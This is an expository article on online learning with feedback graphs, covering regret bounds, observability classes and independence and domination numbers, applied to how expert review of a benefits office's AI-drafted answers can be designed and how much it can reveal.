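# Online learning with feedback graphs and the expert review of related AI outputs

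## Learning from few checks: losses, regret and feedback graphs

Online learning is the part of machine learning theory that deals with repeated decisions. A learner makes a choice, sees some of the consequences and chooses again, with no guarantee that the future will resemble the past. A feedback graph specifies what the learner sees after each choice. Researchers developed these ideas for problems such as placing advertisements, but they also apply to expert review of AI systems run at scale. Such a system produces far more outputs than experts can check. Many of the outputs resemble each other, so the organisation needs to know what it can conclude about the rest after an expert has checked one.

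Expert time is already short. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), an economic study of peer review, cites a survey in which 46 percent of scientists who save time by using AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its outputs. It also cites data from a large journal submission system, where invitations to review more than doubled over eight years while the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43 percent in 2018 to 22 percent in 2024.

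One remedy is to filter outputs before an expert reads them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for mathematical solutions in which one AI component flags possible errors and another confirms or dismisses each of them. At the same low rate of wrongly rejected valid solutions, it sent people 46 percent fewer invalid solutions, on average, than filters that rely on repeated votes by a model. Filtering leaves experts with fewer outputs to review, but each review still settles only one output. Feedback graphs address how one review can count for several.

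That saving depends on the outputs having something in common, and some evidence suggests they do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study with 45 expert scientists, pairs of AI reviews of the same paper overlapped by 21.0 percent in the points they raised, compared with 3.1 percent for pairs of human reviews. However, the overlap measures only which points came up, so a shared point may still be wrong.

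### Rounds, losses and regret

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to answer questions about appeals. For each question the system can give a short answer that contains only the ruling, a full answer that opens with the same ruling and adds the exceptions, or a counter-question that asks the claimant for one more fact. Each incoming question is a *round*, and the three kinds of reply are the *actions* open to the learner, here the program that decides which kind to send. In general there are K actions and T rounds. Every action has a *loss* in every round, a number from 0 to 1 for how bad that reply is or would have been. A *review*, in which an expert reads a reply and grades it, brings the loss to light. Invented losses for five questions might look like this:

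| Action | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Full answer | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Counter-question | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

A learner that sends two short answers, then a counter-question, then two full answers loses 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 2.0. The best single action, always sending the full answer, would have lost 1.3. The difference of 0.7 is the learner's *regret*. Writing $\ell_t(i)$ for the loss of action $i$ in round $t$, and $I_t$ for the action the learner chose,

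$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(I_t) - \min_{i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(i).$$

The benchmark is one action held fixed throughout. Picking the best reply for each question would have lost only 0.8, but no learner can reliably match that when the losses follow no pattern. Because regret adds up losses, it suits work in which no single bad reply is a disaster.

The theory makes no assumption about where the losses come from. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) sets out the usual version, in which an adversary fills in the whole table before the first round and the learner doesn't see it in advance. The textbook gives spam filtering as an example of a problem that needs this caution, because spammers change their messages to get past the filter. The *minimax regret* is the regret of the best possible learner against the worst possible table, so it measures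 how hard the problem is rather than how good a particular learner is.

A learner that follows a deterministic rule does badly by this standard. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a short proof. With two actions, an adversary who knows the rule can assign a loss of 1 to the action it will pick and a loss of 0 to the other, so the learner loses T over T rounds. The learner picks the less-used action in at most half of the rounds, so playing that action throughout would have lost at most T/2, and the regret is at least T/2. The learner can avoid this by choosing at random, with probabilities that shift towards the actions with the better record, because even an adversary who knows the probabilities cannot know the draw. Regret therefore means expected regret from here on, and a learner counts as learning if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that its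 average regret per round tends towards zero.

### Seeing every loss, or only one's own

How slowly regret can grow depends on what the learner sees. Under *full information*, it sees the losses of all actions after each round, a whole column of the table. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an investor who puts everything into one stock each day and can see the prices of all the others that evening. Under *bandit feedback*, a name that comes from slot machines, the learner sees only one entry, the loss of the action it chose. For example, a website that shows a visitor one advertisement observes whether the visitor clicked on it, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on another.

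In the benefits office, full information would mean that an expert grades all three possible replies to every question. After two rounds the learner would know that the totals were 1.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and would have some reason to switch to full answers. With bandit feedback it would know that its short answers scored 0.2 and 0.9, but would have no scores for the other two kinds of reply.

The minimax regret is of order $\sqrt{T \ln K}$ with full information and $\sqrt{KT}$ with bandit feedback. Kocák and Carpentier (2023), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, credit Audibert and Bubeck with the algorithm that attains the bandit rate. No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Valko (2016), in *Bandits on Graphs and Structures*, quotes a theorem of Auer and colleagues showing that some distribution of losses forces a regret of at least $\frac{1}{20}\min(\sqrt{KT},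 T)$.

Even with full information, a learner has some regret, as an example from the textbook shows. Suppose each loss in the table is 0 or 1, decided by a separate toss of a fair coin. Any learner then has an expected total loss of T/2. The best row in hindsight is the luckiest of K rows, so its expected total is lower, about $T/2 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} T \ln K}$. The difference is the learner's expected regret, which arises because the learner can't know in advance which row will be luckiest. It grows very slowly with K.

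Regret is higher under bandit feedback because the learner has to divide its observations among the K actions. *From Bandits to Experts* (Mannor and Shamir, 2011) gives the standard intuition that the learner receives only 1/K of the information. In a rough calculation, a learner that spreads its choices evenly over T rounds sees each action about T/K times, so its estimate of an action's average loss is typically off by about $\sqrt{K/T}$. An error of that size in each of T rounds adds up to $\sqrt{KT}$. The proofs are subtler, since a good learner does not spread its choices evenly. It has to keep trying actions that look poor, in case their early losses were unusually high, and each trial may add to its regret.

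With many actions, full information needs far fewer rounds than bandit feedback. With K = 100, and ignoring constants, reaching an average regret of 0.05 per round takes about 1,800 rounds under full information and 40,000 under bandit feedback. But if an expert had to read every alternative, each of those 1,800 rounds would need 100 reviews, about 180,000 in all, against 40,000 for the bandit learner. The extra losses therefore save expert time only if a review that the expert does anyway reveals them without extra work.

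The same factor appears in work on language models. In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) study a program that sends each prompt to one of K models and can have only m of its T rounds graded. Their regret bound is $\sqrt{K}$ times as large when a grade covers only the model that answered as when it covers all K models, which they attribute to receiving K times less feedback.

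### Feedback graphs

Feedback graphs describe the many cases between seeing one loss and seeing all of them. A *feedback graph* is a directed graph whose nodes are the K actions. A link from action i to action j means that choosing i reveals the loss of j. A *self-loop*, a link from an action to itself, means that choosing the action reveals its own loss.

The two extremes, full information and bandit feedback, are both graphs of this kind. Full information has every possible link, which for the benefits office means three self-loops and six links between different actions, nine in all. Bandit feedback has only the three self-loops. An intermediate case arises because the full answer opens with the same words as the short one. An expert who reads the full answer can therefore grade both, so a link runs from the full answer to the short one. No link runs back, because an expert who reads only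 the short answer doesn't see the exceptions.

Self-loops can be missing too. Alon and colleagues give the example of apple tasting, in which a grower tastes every apple that is thrown away and none that go to market. Discarding an apple reveals the losses of both actions, while shipping it reveals nothing. An AI reply sent out unread is like the shipped apple. How much a missing self-loop slows learning depends on whether the rest of the graph makes up for it, which is what distinguishes strongly from weakly observable graphs.

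Mannor and Shamir introduced the model in 2011 to fill the gap between the two classical settings. They used rewards instead of losses, but the two are equivalent, since a reward of r is a loss of 1 − r. They also let the graph change from round to round and assumed that the learner sees the result of its own action, so bandit feedback is the empty graph in their paper. Their main example is again web advertising. A visitor who clicks on an advertisement for a holiday package in Hawaii would probably have clicked on one for a similar Hawaii package, but a click on running shoes doesn't indicate interest in wheelchair accessories. They also mention sensors that cover overlapping areas, and radio channels, where transmitting on one channel gives some indication of the noise in adjacent bands.

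Their main finding was that the regret depends on the shape of the graph, not just the number of actions. When all links run both ways and the number of rounds is large enough, the regret rate is $\sqrt{\alpha T}$, up to logarithmic factors, with α replacing the K in the bandit rate. Here α is the *independence number*, the size of the largest set of actions with no link between any two of them. It equals K when the graph has only self-loops and 1 when every link is present.

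### Observing a loss and inferring one

The Hawaii example does not quite fit the model it motivates. In the model's standard form, which *Near-Optimal First-Order Regret for Bandits with Feedback Graphs* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) still uses, a link lets the learner observe the neighbour's true loss, just as it observes its own. A click on one Hawaii package only supports an inference about the other package, and that inference may be false.

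For expert review, this difference matters most. The link from the full answer to the short one is an observation, because the expert has read the words in question. But two drafts could be identical except that one gives the deadline for an appeal as 30 days and the other as 90. Almost any measure of textual similarity would rate them as close, yet at most one of them can be right for the same claimant. A rule that copies the expert's verdict from one draft to a similar one would therefore record a loss that nobody has observed.

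Linked actions need not be similar either. Mannor and Shamir tested their algorithms in a simulation with 300 actions, random links and 30,000 rounds. They drew each action's reward independently, so linked actions had no more in common than unlinked ones. The links still helped because the algorithms saw the neighbours' actual rewards. Once they were reasonably dense, the new algorithms earned more than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the links. Valko's survey therefore treats "smoothness of rewards", where neighbouring actions have similar rewards, and "side observations", where the learner sees the neighbours' losses, as separate models with separate algorithms and measures of difficulty.

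Inferring a reward is easily confused with observing it. *Graph Feedback Bandits on Similar Arms* (Qi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) links two actions whenever their average rewards differ by less than a set amount. The motivating example is a music service that can "infer" from a listener's liking for one song that the listener will like a similar one. In the model, though, the learner who observes one reward "simultaneously knows" the rewards of similar actions. The theorems are sound for a learner who does receive those observations, but they don't cover a music service that only guesses at them.

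In the original model, Mannor and Shamir required only that a link give an unbiased estimate of the neighbour's reward, within fixed limits. Single estimates can be wrong, but the errors average out over many rounds. *Online learning with noisy side observations* (Kocák, Neu and Valko, 2026) extends the idea to links of varying quality. Inferring a verdict from a similar output does not guarantee an unbiased estimate. If the short answers to a certain type of question are always a little worse than the full answers they resemble, verdicts borrowed from the full answers will consistently overrate the short ones, and reviewing more full answers will not reveal the error.

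Castiglioni, Lunghi and Marchesi (2026) encountered this problem while studying pricing in *Breaking the $T^{3/4}$ Barrier for Regret Minimization With Bi-Dimensional CDFs*. Their learner infers the reward at one pair of prices from what it observed at another, using an estimated difference that may be off by up to ε. They note that these inferred rewards are biased and that existing analyses of feedback graphs do not cover them. For rewards drawn from a fixed distribution, their analysis gives a regret of order $\sqrt{\alpha T} + \varepsilon T$, again up to logarithmic factors.

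The second term grows linearly with the number of rounds, so it soon dominates. With 100 actions that all resemble each other, α is 1. If ε is 0.05, the bound with borrowed losses after 10,000 rounds is about 100 + 500 = 600, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with about 1,000 for a bandit learner that uses no links. After a million rounds, the bound with borrowed losses is about 51,000, and the bandit learner's is about 10,000. Beyond roughly 32,000 rounds, the learner has a better guarantee if it ignores the resemblance and uses only the losses it has observed.

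## Writing a review scheme down as a feedback graph

To write a review scheme down as a feedback graph, the designer lists the actions, gives each one a loss that includes the cost of any review, and draws a link from each action to every action whose loss it reveals. Most of the difficulty is in specifying the losses and working out which of them each action reveals. A small mistake in either can make a hard problem look easy.

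### From a review process to a graph

The list of actions should cover everything the program can do with a request, not just the replies it can send. Sending a reply without expert review and sending the same reply with it are two actions, because they have different costs and reveal different information.

Their losses have to share one scale, so the designer must decide how many bad replies a review is worth. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) studies a program that labels incoming queries and, for each one, either guesses or pays an expert for the right label. A correct guess earns the highest reward, a wrong guess the lowest, and a call to the expert something in between. To turn these rewards into losses, set the best reward to 0 and the worst to 1:

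$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{best reward} - \text{reward}}{\text{best reward} - \text{worst reward}}.$$

If a correct guess is worth 1, a wrong one −4 and a call to the expert −1, then calling the expert has a loss of 0.4 on a scale where a correct guess has loss 0 and a wrong one has loss 1. On a single query, asking is better than guessing when the guess is more than 40 percent likely to be wrong. The expert's label may also help with later queries, but that benefit does not belong in the loss because the learning algorithm already accounts for it.

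The loss from a review also depends on what happens to the reply. If the expert replaces a bad reply before it goes out, the loss is only the fee. If the expert grades a reply that goes out anyway, the loss is the fee plus the reply's own loss.

The designer can work out what an action reveals by asking what the records will contain at the end of the round, whatever the losses turn out to be. The action gets a link only to actions whose losses someone could compute from those records. Self-loops need care because an action can reveal every loss except its own. In an example from Alon and colleagues, a police officer stands at one of K locations each day and receives a report each evening of all the day's crimes. If there was no crime at the officer's own post, the report doesn't show whether nobody had planned one there or the officer's presence prevented it. Similarly, if an adviser rings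 a claimant before a confusing letter arrives, nobody will ever know whether the claimant would have misread it without the call.

### Forty kinds of answer under two schemes

Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000,000 requests from people who have missed an appeal deadline, and can choose among 40 kinds of answer, divided into 5 groups of 8. The answers in each group give the same advice, such as to appeal late or file a new claim, but differ in length, order and whether they quote the rule. We assume that an expert who has worked out whether the advice fits a claimant's case can score all eight versions against a checklist, so one review reveals eight losses. A real office would need evidence for this assumption. The requests should also be fairly alike, because regret compares the learner with a single kind of answer sent to everyone.

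Under *scheme A*, an expert later judges every answer the office sends. The actions are the 40 kinds of answer. Each has a self-loop and a link to each of the other seven in its group, so the graph has five blocks of eight actions, with every possible link inside a block and none between blocks. That makes 5 × 8 × 8 = 320 links, compared with 1,600 under full information and 40 under bandit feedback. The standard model assumes that the judgement arrives before the next choice, so it only roughly fits an office that judges its letters weeks later.

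*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) makes the same assumption without the groups. Its program either labels a case itself or passes it to one of a changing set of experts. Whenever it predicts a label, it receives feedback on whether that label was correct.

The review fee has no effect on the regret under scheme A. Every action incurs the fee in every round, including the best action in hindsight, so it cancels when the best action's total is subtracted from the learner's. The office still has to pay for a million reviews if it gets a million requests, so low regret is no evidence that it can afford the scheme.

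Under *scheme B*, the office can send an answer unchecked, which reveals nothing, or pay for a review, which reveals a whole group. Each kind of answer now gives rise to two actions. The serving action $s_i$ sends answer $i$ unread, and the review action $r_i$ sends it and has an expert grade it. If $b_t(i)$ is how bad answer $i$ is in round $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $c$ is the fee, the losses are

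$$\ell_t(s_i) = \frac{b_t(i)}{1+c}, \qquad \ell_t(r_i) = \frac{b_t(i)+c}{1+c}.$$

Dividing by 1 + c keeps the losses between 0 and 1, and multiplying the regret by 1 + c converts it back to the office's units. A fee of 0.25 means the office would pay for up to four reviews to prevent one completely wrong answer. At that fee, an answer with a badness of 0.5 has a loss of 0.4 if it goes out unread and 0.6 if an expert grades it.

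The serving actions have no outgoing links. Each review action links to the eight serving actions in its group. Because the office knows the fee, each review action also links to the eight review actions, including itself.

| | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 40 | 40 serving, 40 review |
| An unread answer reveals | (no answer stays unread) | nothing |
| A review reveals | 8 losses | 8 serving losses and 8 review losses |
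| Links, including self-loops | 320 | 640 |
| Self-loops | 40 | 40, all on review actions |
| Reviews over 1,000,000 requests | 1,000,000 | as many as the learner chooses |

There are 40 review actions rather than five because a claimant still receives one particular answer in a review round, and the office wants that answer to be good. If the expert wrote a fresh reply instead, all eight review actions in a group would have the same loss and reveal the same information, so five would be enough.

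Scheme B fits many AI services better than scheme A. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a program decides whether to accept a language model's response or defer the case to human experts. If the program accepts the response, it gets no feedback on whether the response was correct. A completed review reveals whether the model was right, but not whether deferring was the best decision. The experts' queue also has limited capacity, and a fixed graph cannot represent that review is unavailable while the queue is full.

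### Apple tasting and the revealing-action game

Two small games show what makes checking difficult. The first, apple tasting, has only two actions, one that reveals both losses and one that reveals nothing. In the original version, *Apple tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000), the learner accepts or rejects each item and gets feedback only on the items it accepts. A grower who tastes only the discarded apples gets feedback on the rejected items instead. The mathematics is the same, but a designer has to know which items the real process gives feedback on. An office that relies on complaints hears only about answers it has sent, while one that has experts inspect withheld drafts learns only about those drafts.

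For the benefits office, apple tasting means that there is one kind of answer, and the office either sends it unread or passes the request to an expert. *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between a weak and a strong language model in the same way.

The revealing-action game has at least two blind actions, which reveal nothing, and a separate action that reveals every loss but incurs a loss itself. In the version Alon and colleagues describe, the revealing action always has a loss of 1, so it is never better than a blind action. An office plays this game if it has two kinds of answer, learns nothing from either when it goes out unread, and always incurs a greater loss from a review than from sending either answer.

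In apple tasting, the only alternative to the blind action reveals the blind action's loss. That alternative may also be the better action, in which case playing it for information adds no regret. In the revealing-action game, a learner can switch between two blind actions forever without finding out which is better. Each observation requires a round of the revealing action, which the learner would never choose for any other reason. Regret therefore grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$ in the revealing-action game, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ in apple tasting.

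Apple tasting still requires some deliberate checking. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs*, point out that a learner playing the blind action must switch to the revealing one to discover that the blind action has become worse. But a second kind of unread answer removes the advantage of apple tasting, because the learner can then switch from one blind action to another. The forty-answer example under scheme B has 40 blind actions, so it resembles the revealing-action game.

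Many papers call the revealing-action game *label-efficient prediction*, but *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) distinguishes the two. In its revealing-action game, the revealing action is a node in the graph, and choosing it uses up the round and incurs that action's loss. In label-efficient prediction, the learner chooses an ordinary action, incurs its loss, and separately decides whether to query the losses, aiming to query as rarely as possible. Scheme B combines the two because a review action sends an ordinary answer and adds a priced query.

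*On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) shows how to convert one game into the other. The learner plays the revealing action with a fixed probability q in each round, and the regret bound gains a term qTc for the fees. If the benefits office reviewed 1 percent of its million answers at a fee of 0.25, it would make about 10,000 reviews and add about 2,500 to its total loss. Wei and colleagues limit the number of reviews instead of adding a fee for each one. Their program can also request grades for past prompts, whereas in a feedback graph an action reveals only losses from the current round.

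### Feedback graphs within partial monitoring

Both games are also examples of *partial monitoring*, a more general model in which the feedback need not be a loss. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) defines the model with two matrices that the learner knows in advance. In each round the environment picks a hidden outcome (a column) and the learner picks an action (a row). The learner sees only the symbol at that position in the feedback matrix H, and not its loss, which is the corresponding entry in the loss matrix L.

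Suppose a draft reply is either right or wrong, and the program can send it, withhold it or ask an expert at a cost of c. Apart from the labels, this is the spam filter that Balagopalan and colleagues use as an example. With the rows in that order, and the columns standing for a right and a wrong draft,

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ c & c \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} x & x \\ x & x \\ y & z \end{pmatrix}.$$

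The symbols are arbitrary, and all that matters is whether the symbols within a row differ. Sending produces an x whether the draft is right or wrong, so it reveals nothing, and the same is true of withholding. Asking produces a y or a z, which reveals the losses of all three actions. In the corresponding feedback graph, the only links run from asking to every action. Without the middle row, the game is apple tasting.

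Alon and colleagues show that any feedback graph with losses of 0 or 1 can take this form. Their matrices have one column for every possible assignment of losses to the K actions. Two columns have the same symbol in an action's row exactly when they agree on every loss that the action reveals. The translation preserves how fast regret grows. But it needs $2^K$ columns, which is about 1.1 trillion for the 40 actions of scheme A, so a graph that describes the feedback correctly is far more compact.

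Some review schemes can't be written as a feedback graph. If experts say only which of two drafts is better, they don't reveal the loss of either one. *Utility-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game* (2015) handles comparisons of this kind. Bartók and colleagues give a pricing example in which a vendor names a price and sees only whether the buyer accepts it. After a sale, the vendor's loss is the extra amount the buyer would have paid, which the vendor doesn't see.

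The vendor can still compare neighbouring prices. Suppose 60 percent of buyers accept a price of 3, 50 percent accept a price of 4, and a lost sale costs 2. Raising the price from 3 to 4 earns 1 more from 50 percent of buyers and loses the sale to 10 percent, an improvement of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per round. The vendor can therefore estimate the difference between two losses even though no sale reveals its own loss, and a learner needs only such differences to choose between actions.

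A fixed graph also fails when what an action reveals depends on the outcome. For example, when the deferral program from *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* chooses among ten labels, feedback that its label was right also reveals that the other nine were wrong, but after feedback that its label was wrong, any of the other nine could be correct.

Partial monitoring can also use known relations between losses. In the matrices for the draft reply, let p be the share of drafts that are wrong. Always sending loses p per round on average, always withholding loses 1 − p, and always asking loses c. If c is above 1/2, asking is never the best fixed action, because one of the other two loses at most 1/2. The learner then has to choose between two blind actions, as in the revealing-action game. If c is below 1/2, sending is best when p is below c, withholding is best when p is above 1 −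 c, and asking is best in between, where the learner gets its information without extra loss.

*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) makes this precise for games with two outcomes. It discards the actions that are never strictly best and orders the rest by their loss under the first outcome. Apart from some borderline cases, a game with a revealing action is hard if two neighbours in this order are both blind, and easy otherwise. Cutting the fee from 0.6 to 0.4 therefore turns this game from hard to easy. The feedback graph is the same at both fees because it allows the losses to vary freely, including the case where asking is always the worst choice. An office whose experts charge a fixed fee may face an easier problem than its graph indicates.

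### Common modelling mistakes

An office that treats reviews as free sets c to 0. In scheme B, reviewing an answer then has the same loss as sending it unread, and it reveals 16 losses instead of none. Reviewing every answer therefore adds nothing to the learner's regret, and scheme B turns into scheme A, with a million reviews. The same happens if the accounts spread the cost of the review department evenly over all answers, because a charge added to every action cancels out of the regret. To prevent this, the office has to charge the fee to the review actions alone.

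If serving an answer does not reveal its loss, the graph should not have a self-loop for that answer. An office that receives complaints can get this wrong by recording every answer that nobody complains about as a good one. Suppose one kind of answer is wrong 20 percent of the time, and every claimant who receives a wrong one complains. Another kind is wrong 30 percent of the time, but its mistakes are harder to notice and only one in ten leads to a complaint. The office will record error rates of 20 percent and 3 percent. A learner that uses these records will settle on the second kind, which is actually worse, and more data of the same kind will only reinforce that choice. Over a million requests, this means about 100,000 extra errors.

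The most damaging mistake is to include an action whose loss the learner can never observe. Alon and colleagues prove that the regret can then be at least T/4, or 250,000 over a million requests, however carefully the learner reviews its other actions. The unseen action could have a loss of 0 in every round or 1 in every round, and the learner cannot tell which. The designer can catch this mistake by checking that every action has at least one incoming link.

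A filter can easily create such a gap. Suppose an AI judge flags suspicious answers and experts read only those. Experts never see the answers that the judge passes, so the action of sending those answers has no incoming link. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that a judge cannot refer failures it does not recognise, and recommends random review of the unflagged cases. Where experts are called in only when two assessments disagree, it recommends also reviewing a random sample of the agreements, since both assessments may contain the same error. In the graph, random review adds the missing incoming link.

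The link holds only if the reviewer's grade is the true loss. The same paper advises hiding the judge's verdict from auditors, citing a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. A reviewer who has seen a wrong verdict may repeat it, and the office would then record the judge's error as an observed loss.

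## Reading the achievable regret off the graph

The feedback graph's shape determines how slowly regret can grow, whatever algorithm the learner runs. The growth rate depends on which actions reveal each loss and how many actions the learner has to look at separately. Alon and colleagues use these two properties to sort all feedback graphs into three classes, each with its own rate.

### Strong, weak and no observability

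An action is *observable* if at least one action, possibly itself, links to it. It is *strongly observable* if it has a self-loop or if all the other actions link to it. An observable action that is not strongly observable is *weakly observable*. A graph is strongly observable if all its actions are, weakly observable if all its actions are observable but at least one is only weakly so, and unobservable if any action has no incoming link.

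The benefits office's three replies can illustrate all three classes. Suppose experts grade every short answer and every full answer that goes out, so both have self-loops. Nobody can grade a counter-question, because the claimant's reply changes the case before an expert sees it. An expert who grades an answer may notice, however, that the office should have asked for another fact first. The class of the graph then depends on which answers allow that judgement:

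| Replies that reveal the loss of the counter-question | Class of the graph |
|---|---|
| Neither | Unobservable |
| Only the full answer | Weakly observable |
| Both the short and the full answer | Strongly observable |

The difference between the last two rows matters most when the short answer and the counter-question are almost equally good and the full answer is clearly worse. The learner can compare the two better replies without sending bad ones only in the last row.

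When there are two actions, "all the others" means one action, so a graph of two actions is never weakly observable. Apple tasting is therefore strongly observable. The revealing-action game is weakly observable because it has a second blind action.

### The independence number and the weak domination number

The independence number α matters for strongly observable graphs. It is the size of the largest set of actions with no links between them in either direction, not counting self-loops. In the office's original graph, every reply has a self-loop, and the only other link runs from the full answer to the short one. The set can therefore contain the counter-question and either answer, but not both answers, so α is 2.

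For weakly observable graphs, the achievable regret depends on the weak domination number δ, the smallest number of actions that together reveal the losses of all weakly observable actions. Suppose there are six unread answers and three kinds of review. The first reveals the losses of answers 1, 2 and 3, the second those of 3 and 4, and the third those of 4, 5 and 6. The first and third together reveal all six losses, and no single review does, so δ is 2.

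The two numbers can be far apart. In a star with self-loops, one action reveals every loss and each of the others reveals only its own. The other K − 1 actions have no links between them, so α is K − 1, although a single action is enough to reveal every loss.

### The three rates

Alon and colleagues' theorem applies to a graph that is fixed and known in advance, with at least two actions and at least K³ rounds. Up to logarithmic factors, the minimax regret is of order

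$$
\begin{cases}
\sqrt{\alpha T} & \text{if the graph is strongly observable,}\\
\delta^{1/3}\, T^{2/3} & \text{if it is weakly observable,}\\
T & \text{if it is unobservable.}
\end{cases}
$$

The first line matches the classical rates for full information and bandit feedback, up to logarithmic factors. A single algorithm, Exp3.G, attains the first and second rates.

These two rates differ greatly in practice. Reaching an average regret of ε per round takes about α/ε² rounds in a strongly observable graph and δ/ε³ in a weakly observable one. If α and δ are both 5 and the target is 0.01, that means about 50,000 rounds in the first case and 5 million in the second. Halving the target multiplies the first figure by four and the second by eight.

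### Why no learner can do better

The T/4 bound for unobservable graphs comes from an adversary who tosses a coin once to decide whether the unobserved action has a loss of 0 or 1 in every round. All other actions have a loss of 1/2. Suppose the learner plays the unobserved action M times. If that action's loss is 1, the regret is M/2, and if its loss is 0, the regret is (T − M)/2. Nothing the learner sees depends on the coin, so M doesn't either, and the average of the two cases is T/4. At least one of the two loss tables therefore causes regret of at least T/4.

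For weakly observable graphs, the adversary hides one slightly better action among many that the learner can observe only by playing actions with high loss. Alon and colleagues prove that the weakly observable actions include a set of δ actions, up to logarithmic factors, that have no links between them, and that no action in the graph reveals more than ln K of this set. The adversary gives every action outside the set a loss of 1. Inside the set, losses are 0 or 1 with equal probability, except that one action has an average loss of 1/2 − ε.

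To see any loss in the set, the learner has to play an action outside it, which costs at least 1/2 more than playing one inside. Telling an average of 1/2 from one of 1/2 − ε takes about 1/ε² observations, for the same reason that a slightly biased coin takes many tosses to detect. Checking the whole set therefore costs about δ/ε². A learner that doesn't check will usually play the wrong action and lose ε in each round, or εT in total. The adversary chooses ε to make the cheaper option as expensive as possible, which happens when the two costs are equal:

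$$\varepsilon T = \frac{\delta}{\varepsilon^2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon = \left(\frac{\delta}{T}\right)^{1/3} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon T = \delta^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}.$$

A similar calculation explains the rate for strongly observable graphs. The adversary picks α unlinked actions and again makes one of them better by ε. This time the learner can observe these actions by playing them, and each such round adds only ε to the regret. The α/ε² observations therefore add α/ε, and setting that equal to εT gives a regret of √(αT). Mannor and Shamir proved a lower bound of 0.06√(αT) when T is at least 374α³. Their proof assumes self-loops, but Alon and colleagues note that adding missing self-loops leaves α unchanged and can only help the learner, so the bound also holds without them.

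The condition on T is there because of actions outside the unlinked set. If one of them reveals all α losses at once, the learner can finish checking in 1/ε² rounds, adding regret of up to 1 per round. With ε = √(α/T), the total is up to T/α, which is less than √(αT) only when T is below α³. In a longer run, a high-loss action that reveals everything is not worth using.

### How small changes to the graph change the rate

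A learner that never sees its own loss can still match the full-information regret rate, up to a constant factor. In a clique without self-loops, as in the police officer example, each action reveals the losses of all the others but not its own. Alon and colleagues prove that the regret on this graph is at most 5√(T ln K). This rate is possible because, for any two actions, playing one reveals the loss of the other.

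Splitting that clique into two separate cliques without self-loops removes the advantage. An action in one clique reveals nothing about the other, so every action is weakly observable. *Improved Algorithms for Bandit with Graph Feedback via Regret Decomposition* (He and Zhang, 2022) shows that the achievable regret is then of order $T^{2/3}$ times the cube root of the sum of the logarithms of the clique sizes.

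The star with self-loops is even more fragile. It is strongly observable, with a rate of about √(KT). If one outer action loses its self-loop, only the centre reveals that action's loss, and the rate becomes $T^{2/3}$. With 10 actions and a million rounds, this raises the order of the regret from about 3,000 to 10,000. By contrast, removing the central action's links to the others barely changes the rate over a long run, because α only rises from K − 1 to K.

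He and Zhang explain the jump by dividing the regret between the two kinds of action. The strongly observable actions contribute regret that grows with √T, while C weakly observable actions contribute regret of order $C^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, which eventually dominates. The size of the rest of the graph then no longer matters. A designer who cannot make every action strongly observable can still reduce regret by keeping the number of weakly observable actions small, but the first one adds the most regret because it changes the growth from √T to $T^{2/3}$.

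### The rates for forty kinds of answer

The office's forty-answer example has a million requests, which satisfies the theorem's condition under both schemes because K³ is 64,000 for scheme A's 40 actions and 512,000 for scheme B's 80 actions.

Under scheme A, where an expert judges every answer, each action has a self-loop, so the graph is strongly observable. If a review revealed only the loss of the reviewed answer, α would be 40. With five groups of eight, a set of unlinked answers can contain at most one from each group, so α is 5.

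Under scheme B, where the learner chooses whether to pay for a review, the 40 serving actions have no self-loops and only some of the review actions reveal their losses. They are therefore weakly observable. Without groups, covering them takes 40 different review actions. With groups it takes five, one per group. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the rates are:

| | Without sharing | With groups of eight | Saving |
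|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme A | √(40 × 1,000,000) ≈ 6,300 | √(5 × 1,000,000) ≈ 2,240 | 2.8 times |
| Scheme B | 40^(1/3) × 10,000 ≈ 34,200 | 5^(1/3) × 10,000 ≈ 17,100 | 2 times |

In both schemes a review reveals eight times as many answers, yet regret falls by a factor of √8 ≈ 2.8 under scheme A and only 8^(1/3) = 2 under scheme B. Halving ε, the smallest difference the learner can detect, takes four times as many observations. Under scheme A, each observation then adds half as much regret, because the learner makes it by sending an answer that is at most about ε worse than the best. The total regret from checking therefore only doubles. Under scheme B, each review adds the same regret whatever the value of ε, so the total quadruples. Revealing eight times as many answers per review therefore reduces ε by less under scheme B.

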